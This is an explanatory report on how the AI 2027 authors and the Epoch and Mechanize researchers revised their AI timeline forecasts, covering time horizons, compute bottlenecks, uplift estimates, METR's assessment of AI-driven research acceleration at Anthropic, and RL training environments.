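# How the AI 2027 authors and the Epoch and Mechanize researchers revised their AI forecasts after 2025

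## What did the two sides claim in spring 2025?

In spring 2025, two small groups of forecasters published AI timelines nearly two decades apart, although they had argued with each other before and looked at much the same data. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, most often the ability to do nearly all human mental work. Researchers usually call that level artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

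One group was the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. On April 3, 2025, it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop up to superintelligence and beyond. Kokotajlo's co-authors were Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

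The other group came out of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were researchers there. In April 2025 Besiroglu and Erdil were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Barnett also left Epoch to join it. "Epoch camp" is a convenient but loose label for the three, because Epoch AI is separate from Mechanize and holds no single view on timelines.

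### The AI 2027 forecast

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI help, and in March 2027 it has a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define that term strictly in *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

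The scenario then describes an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Forecasters call the loop "software-only" if it needs no extra computing hardware. Another AI 2027 supplement, the *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long each remaining step would take human researchers working only on software, and then how much AI would shorten it. Its central estimate was that humans would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human. At 25 times the human pace, that would take nine months, and the pace would keep rising towards 250 times. In the scenario, the step takes from August to November 2027, and superintelligence arrives in December. The supplement's median for superintelligence was a little later, April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

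The date for the coder came largely from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The evaluation group METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end. Lifland and Jurkovic's central guess for the doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland also gave a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, which in their model meant that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

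The forecast depends heavily on that last assumption. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is a tenth shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the time horizon passes every finite length in under four years. Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, but allowed for anything from one month to 1,200 years. Starting from the 15-minute horizon (at 80% success) of early 2025, the horizon would reach ten working years after about 37 months and 1,200 years only four months later. If every doubling took 4.5 months, going from ten years to 1,200 would take two and a half years.

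### Median and mode

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spread the remaining 45% over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, which is the median. This forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking the event would probably come later.

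According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when AI 2027 was published. For the superhuman coder alone, Lifland gave 2030, Jurkovic gave 2028, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch arrived at 2033. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, and he changed it to 2028 just before publication. Lifland later told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Many readers took the title for a confident prediction anyway, and in November 2025 the team added a note about the mode, or single most likely year, to the scenario's opening page. Kokotajlo and Lifland have both changed their dates since.

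### The case for 2045

Later in April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disclosed that he had personally invested in Mechanize. Patel asked when AI could replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045 for AI that can do everything a person can do remotely, and Besiroglu said perhaps five years sooner.

Their reasoning started from how often AI had gained a major new competence. Besiroglu counted roughly one every three years over about ten years: game-playing, then language, then abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. In that time the computing power behind the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about three per competence. Several more competences seemed necessary, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently and understanding images and sound as people do. Yet Besiroglu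 saw room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and power plants would absorb a sizeable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that would be enough for about one more competence. The argument depends on which competences are counted, and nobody has a principled way of counting them, but it does explain how people who take computing power seriously could arrive at 2045.

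Both of them expected explosive economic growth, which in the interview meant more than 30% a year, to come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did rise sharply, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, so the name leaves out most of what happened.

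The Epoch and Mechanize researchers did not all agree. In a March 2025 conversation on Epoch AI's podcast, Erdil and Barnett compared their median forecasts for when economic growth would first exceed 5% for a couple of years. Barnett said 10 to 15 years and Erdil about 35. Erdil also said that AI able to do any remote job was maybe 30 years off, down from the 40 he had given in a November 2023 debate with Kokotajlo. He shortened his forecast mainly because OpenAI's revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and he had expected that growth to slow. His new forecast put the milestone around 2055, a decade later than the date he gave Patel for what sounds like the same milestone. A forecaster's median for something this remote is evidently imprecise, so a shift of a few years is not very significant.

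### Can research speed up without more chips?

The two groups disagreed most sharply about whether AI research can accelerate itself without more computing hardware. If it can, automating AI research alone is enough to bring superintelligence quickly, and the slower automation of other work comes afterwards. Otherwise, progress has to wait until more chip factories and power stations are built.

Economists call two inputs complementary when a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Erdil's example was an army, where excellent leadership does not get far with 100 soldiers. AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and the experiments run on chips. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), worked through the objection with a standard formula, Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where Y is the pace of software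 progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, today's level, the pace has a ceiling, because L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit. With ρ at −0.2, that ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company has and however clever they are.

A 30-fold ceiling would stop the AI 2027 scenario partway. Its superhuman AI researcher speeds up algorithmic progress 25-fold, which is just under the ceiling, but the next two milestones have multipliers of 250 and 2,000. To reach 2,000 on this formula, ρ has to be closer to zero than about −0.09. Economists' estimates from other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. An Epoch AI post that Davidson quotes used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six.

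Besiroglu offered Patel more direct evidence that computing power drives software progress. He said that algorithms in traditional software have improved by about 30% a year, close to the rate at which hardware improved, and that progress in AI algorithms sped up in the deep learning era, when spending on chips did too. He added that the big ideas tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and that many of these ideas, including the transformer design behind language models, were ways of using chips better. Patel was not persuaded that the correlation was causal, and pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. Erdil replied that computing power is only one possible bottleneck, so the theory isn't refuted if a badly run laboratory wastes a large stock of chips.

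Davidson replied that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten. Their data show the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also get smarter and faster. Perhaps his strongest point was that the scarce input is experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs.

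A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter for algorithmic progress. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

That reply is a good one, but Davidson has weaker support for his preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0. He relies mainly on conversations with AI researchers and a sense that a ceiling below ten is implausible. Within that range, the bottleneck slows progress only late in the process. In the piece, which Forethought published as a rough research note, Davidson put the chance of a very large software-only explosion, at least five orders of magnitude of improvement in under a year, at 10–40%.

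The AI 2027 team accepted that the bottleneck existed. In their scenario, OpenBrain gets the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander agreed that the bottleneck would slow progress, but argued that many small gains, from faster thinking to better use of each chip, would compound into a takeoff of about a year. The team had also surveyed AI researchers, who mostly expected AI help to speed them up somewhat even without more chips. Erdil objected to this kind of evidence because a researcher who imagines having fewer chips still benefits from discoveries that others make with more. Nobody has tested the effect of fewer chips on a whole industry. Besiroglu called the data "really quite poor", but also said that if AGI did arrive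 in 2027, a software-only explosion would be quite likely, because AGI that early would have come mostly from better software.

### From benchmark scores to useful work

The other large disagreement was about what you can infer from an AI's test score. Erdil complained to Patel that METR's tasks have to be compact and self-contained, with a clear measure of success, or METR could not grade them. Real research involves huge codebases and vague instructions. A person who does well on the artificial tasks is probably a good researcher, because in people the skills go together, though they may not in AI. Besiroglu gave the example of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that was perhaps the best at competitive programming but was not the best at helping people write code.

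This view drew on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for AI, and the reverse. Claude, Anthropic's model, could give a player decent advice on getting through a cave in the game *Pokémon Red*, but when it played the game itself, it was stuck in that cave for 48 hours. Erdil told Barnett that in five years AI had improved enormously at mathematics and programming but only slowly at this kind of practical competence, and that most jobs depend on the latter.

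Kokotajlo attributed the same weakness to too little training. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that companies had barely begun to train them for those. Companies would do so through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Besiroglu conceded that the solution might look simple in hindsight, but he expected it to require years of supporting inventions first.

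Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate the gap between doing well on tests and doing real work. They took RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, assumed that AI would soon match the best humans on it, and listed what would still be missing, including handling large codebases, working without ready-made feedback, and running several projects at once. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The FutureSearch forecasters' estimates for the same list add up to about 75. They thought that learning to work without ready-made feedback would take 18 months, compared with Lifland's six. Even people who accepted the framework could differ by years, and Erdil would have said that the list was too short.

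A more direct measure is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, so an uplift of 2x means they work twice as fast. In spring 2025 the evidence for uplift was mostly anecdotal. Patel cited an AI researcher who reported saving four to eight hours a week in familiar areas and 24 to 36 in unfamiliar ones, but Erdil doubted that such claims matched the data. The AI Futures Project later gave uplift a much larger role in its forecasts, as in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

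Besiroglu told Patel that he would count it as evidence against long timelines if an AI could download a newly released video game, with no guides to it in its training data, and finish it. He also said that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not change his view much, but $500 billion would.

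## How did the AI 2027 authors change their dates, and why?

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. By November 2026, both thought AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, as it does in their scenario.

The AI 2027 team's dates are hard to compare because the team kept changing the milestone it was forecasting. It first forecast the superhuman coder, but in December 2025 it switched to the Automated Coder (AC), which is slightly easier to reach. A company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has to be good at deciding what to research. A company has a SAR when it would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least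 as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do any white-collar job. The team plots its old "AGI" forecasts as forecasts of TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
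| August 2026 | AC | slightly earlier than in April | slightly earlier than in April |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all the authors) | same |

The years in the table are medians. The AC dates for December and April come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November 2026 forecasts come from the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to late 2029 understates his delay, because the first date is for AGI and the second is for AC, a much easier milestone. In 2026 his forecast moved earlier, again by more than the difference between the dates, because the November date is for a harder milestone than the April date.

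Since August 2026, the team has also assumed, when giving dates, that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the team's supplementary materials had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown, while some authors were assuming there wouldn't be one.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The December 2025 forecasts came with a new model, the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explained that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

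This assumption matters because any speed-up in AI research before coding is fully automated brings that milestone closer. If full automation is 60 months away at today's pace, AI help that makes research 1.5 times as fast on average would shorten the wait to 40 months. An average of 1.1 times would shorten it only to about 55. The new model still allowed for an intelligence explosion after the milestone, but it included a smaller speed-up beforehand.

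Lifland's own date moved less than the model's. The old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he suspected the model was missing things. His new median for AC was early 2032, about two years later. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than the old model's date, and he again set his forecast later than the model's, though by less than before.

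Press reports in January 2026 presented all this as a retreat from a prediction of 2027, and the AI Futures Project published a clarification that month. The year in the title had been the mode, or single most likely year, so comparing it with the new medians exaggerates the delay. The widely quoted date of 2034 is later than both men's medians for automated coding, which were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. It makes sense only as a date for something more advanced, such as superintelligence.

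### Why they moved earlier in April 2026

The December model based its estimate of AC's arrival on how fast METR's time horizons were growing and how long a horizon AC would require. By April 2026 the team had revised both estimates. METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

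A simplified example shows roughly how large these changes are. A one-hour horizon has to double 12.6 times to reach three years and 11 times to reach one year, counting 2,000 working hours in a year. Reaching three years takes 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling, while reaching one year takes 44 months at 4 months per doubling. About two thirds of the difference comes from the faster doubling. The actual model also allows doublings to get shorter over time, which would reduce both totals.

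METR measures the doubling time, but the required horizon is a guess, and Kokotajlo divided it by three because of one model. The AI Futures Project also cited other evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated AI research sooner than the team did, though the team gave this little weight. Events also seemed to be moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, and at that pace AC would arrive in 2028.

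### Forecasting from uplift

In August 2026 the team stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC), and the team was not sure that any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI increases the productivity of software engineers at AI companies.

An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all, so the quantity of interest is how far uplift exceeds 1. The team assumed that this excess grows exponentially, which gives a short formula:

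months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, 20x at AC and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Months to AC | Arrival |
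|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 20x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, and it is hard to measure. The 4x figure is the geometric mean from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The 1.04x figure is the low end of a METR trial with software developers, which METR thought was biased downwards, and Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound.

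The 3.5-month doubling time also came from Anthropic's staff. The uplift they reported had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened that to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was above the company's long-run trend. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the growth rate is still informative, as the team also thought, if they always overestimate by a similar amount. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

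The team also extrapolated revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and the authors guessed what revenue a company with an AC would have. Kokotajlo was struck that the extrapolations from horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for this update, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

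### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, the team changed its dates again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

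The published part of the evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the drop, that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

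The result also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos, with no lasting change in speed.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

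Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the published scores, but readers have to rely on METR's account of it.

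Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

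### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). By that estimate, real progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, after a year in which the team had considered it behind. The estimate also conflicted with the August version of their model, which gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive on the team.

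Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Better models come from both more training compute and better algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the necessary increase in researchers' work, or uplift, is the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra squared a range of 2 to 3 and got an uplift of 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, so the uplift needed by now may be around 10x. In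 informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about 12x.

Cotra's square-root rule corresponds to ρ = 0 in the formula Davidson used to study compute bottlenecks, and at that value progress has no ceiling. If ρ is −0.4, the figure for American manufacturing, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would take an uplift of about 11x instead of the rule's 6x, and tripling its speed would take about 22x. So if METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, either Anthropic's researchers are getting an extraordinary amount of help or the bottleneck is weaker than in manufacturing.

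The team used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive. Most of them relied on METR's findings or on figures from Anthropic.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI has automated | late 2027 |
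| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-only explosion | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different inputs and discards the runs that don't match METR's estimate. The forecast date moved later when the team also required runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because the runs that did so were speeding up less steeply. Few runs survived, and the model had given the present situation a very low probability, so its forecast of what comes next may also be wrong. The team looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

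The straight-line method is more persuasive because it does not depend on AI accelerating research any further. However, it requires a good measure of research taste, and the evidence for that is limited. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also warned that self-reported uplift might be too high.

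### Objections to the November forecast

Within weeks of writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, Karthik Tadepalli became less comfortable with them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) first objects that METR studied only AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate that research but doubt that TED-AI would follow quickly, because AI would still need data from other kinds of work. METR's findings don't address that step. This is a serious problem for the 35–65% forecast of TED-AI before 2028, but much less of a problem for the SAR forecast.

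Tadepalli also noted that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That correction alone is modest, since it leaves a factor of about 1.6 in a twofold acceleration unexplained.

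The objection to the reported uplift is stronger. Staff gave the 12x figure through emoji reactions in Slack polls. Tadepalli calculated that even a true 7x uplift would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3x and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12. The true uplift is higher, as Tadepalli also expected, because the comparison leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, an acceleration of 1.11 from uplift and 1.24 from experiment compute would multiply to about 1.4, the same figure METR found when it included other companies' models. That may be a coincidence, but it shows that a much less dramatic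 explanation fits some of the published numbers.

Another objection is that some research is hard to grade, which was also one of Erdil's main concerns in 2025. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), ronbodkin adapted the team's model by splitting research taste into two parts. The first is predicting whether a small experiment will also work at large scale, which a company can check and train for. The second is judging whether a better score means a better model in practice, which is much harder to check. In the adapted model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both parts improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. Both the team's rate for the second part and ronbodkin's slower one are assumptions, not measurements.

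Not everyone who shares the team's general outlook accepted the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed AI down.

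## What did Mechanize and Epoch write next, and did their forecasts move?

While the AI 2027 authors kept changing their dates, Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett appear to have published no new ones after April 2025. Their latest forecast is probably the one in Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), which gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. That agrees with the 2045 date he gave Patel. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks fifteen forecasters, including Erdil and Besiroglu. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, though Besiroglu did not. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 also moved earlier, but FutureSearch does not say whether Erdil or Besiroglu updated then.

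Neither Mechanize nor Epoch AI appears to have responded to the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast by early December. Mechanize's work doesn't show when its founders now expect full automation, because a company that expects it in 2045 has as much reason to sell training tasks today as one that expects it in 2028.

In 2025 Mechanize's three founders published a series of essays on how AI would learn to do whole jobs. When they announced the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said it would build simulated workplaces for AI to learn in, and noted that the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year. Mechanize now sells RL environments, which are simulated settings with tasks and an automatic grader, to leading AI laboratories. In the essays, the founders argue roughly that progress depends on buying more and better environments, and they profit if those laboratories agree.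 They may still be right, and readers can check most of their arithmetic.

### Why coding agents needed supervision

By May 2025 AI could beat most software engineers at narrow coding tasks, but engineers could not trust it to work on a project unsupervised. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, wrote that AI was unreliable, handled long contexts badly and could act independently only on a narrow range of tasks. They granted that AI learns much less efficiently than the human brain, but thought the remedy was better training data rather than new algorithms. Even with enough computing power, there was too little text in 1980 to train GPT-4, and they thought agents in 2025 faced a similar shortage of training data.

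They proposed first training a model on records of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to earn some reward, and then training it with RL in realistic environments. Existing environments were crude, and the authors compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access and without ever working with more than two people at once. Grading was another obstacle, because a program can check whether code passes tests but can't easily judge whether the code is maintainable, or whether an agent has understood a customer who has only a vague idea of what they want.

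Erdil and his co-authors expected software engineering to be among the first white-collar jobs that AI would partly automate and among the last that it would automate completely. They count the job as completely automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise, even to plan products or coordinate teams. A company could have an Automated Coder for years before it reached that point, so their forecast can be compatible with AI 2027, in which the superhuman coder arrives before the other milestones.

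### Replication training

Three weeks later, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicted where the missing data would come from. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers took a language model and trained it further for each task. GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. The authors thought RL was still at the earlier stage, because laboratories trained models on a few narrow tasks and the resulting skills broke down outside them. They expected that models trained in thousands of varied environments would adapt quickly to new tasks.

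They estimated the scale from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. That stage of training used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. Using as much computing for RL as laboratories then used for the main training of their best models would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many. If the computing per problem stays the same, the time a person would need also grows a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years. They rounded this to the order of 10,000 years, similar to the total human effort behind the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

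These are years of work around the clock. In working years of 2,000 hours, DeepSeek's problems come to 25 years and the larger run to 25,000. The authors acknowledged that the ratio of computing to task time is less certain, because a laboratory needs fewer problems if its model attempts each one more times. A thousandfold increase can also happen only once at this price, because after RL costs as much as the rest of training, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

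Nobody could write thousands of years' worth of tasks by hand, so the authors proposed replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new one that behaves identically. Grading is comparatively simple because it only checks whether the two programs behave the same way, although writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering. Any existing software can become a task, including small encryption tools, websites and games. To copy a program of 10,000 lines, a model has to follow instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep going when something looks almost good enough. The authors thought models were weak at all of these.

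*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a reason why more RL may not bring the gains that GPT-3's training did. In ordinary training on text, the model learns something from every token (a word or piece of a word) it predicts. In RL, it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback. If the grader only passes or fails a 500,000-token attempt, the model gets at most one bit of information from it. Partial scores help, but RL still uses a great deal of compute for each thing the model learns. Mechanize's argument therefore requires the lessons from RL to be unusually valuable. Mechanize's essay supports this with the GPT-3 analogy but doesn't measure how valuable those lessons are.

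In August, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens by then, five times the length they were seeing. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, one attempt would cost $7.50. DeepSeek had its model try each problem 64 times, which would bring the cost to $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring it to $2,400. They reasoned that tasks and computing power are complementary, like leadership and soldiers in Erdil's army example, so a laboratory spending $2,400 to run a task would be foolish to spend only $100 making it.

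However, complementary inputs don't have to cost the same amount. A laboratory may need good tasks and still pay only a few hundred dollars for one that is good enough. The price of Grok 4 also includes a profit margin, so it measures the true cost only if the company could have sold that computing power to customers instead. Mechanize, which then had about 35 staff, wrote on an undated recruitment page that one engineer takes roughly a week to make a task. A week of that work costs several thousand dollars, so Mechanize's own tasks probably do cost about what the essay predicted. But one supplier's costs don't establish what laboratories pay on average.

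Slow, careful work of this kind also seems hard to reconcile with the volume the June essay called for. The larger training run needs about 50 million hours of task time, or 300,000 month-long projects. If each of Mechanize's 35 staff made one task a week, the company would produce fewer than 2,000 a year. AI would have to make most of the tasks to reach 300,000, and according to the recruitment page, it already does part of this work.

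The June essay also expressed doubt that replication training would be the last step to full automation of labour. It predicted AI that could complete very complex software projects from precise specifications, but not necessarily manage people or plan well outside software. It expressed hope that replication training would lead to a further method, which it did not describe.

### Very large software projects in 2026

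Within a year, AI could largely do what the June essay described. Ryan Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that publicly available models had a 50% time horizon between a month and several years on software work that was easy and cheap to check and didn't require many new ideas. He gave Claude two projects that would each have taken people 3 to 30 years of work, and it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One of the resulting programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low in both programs.

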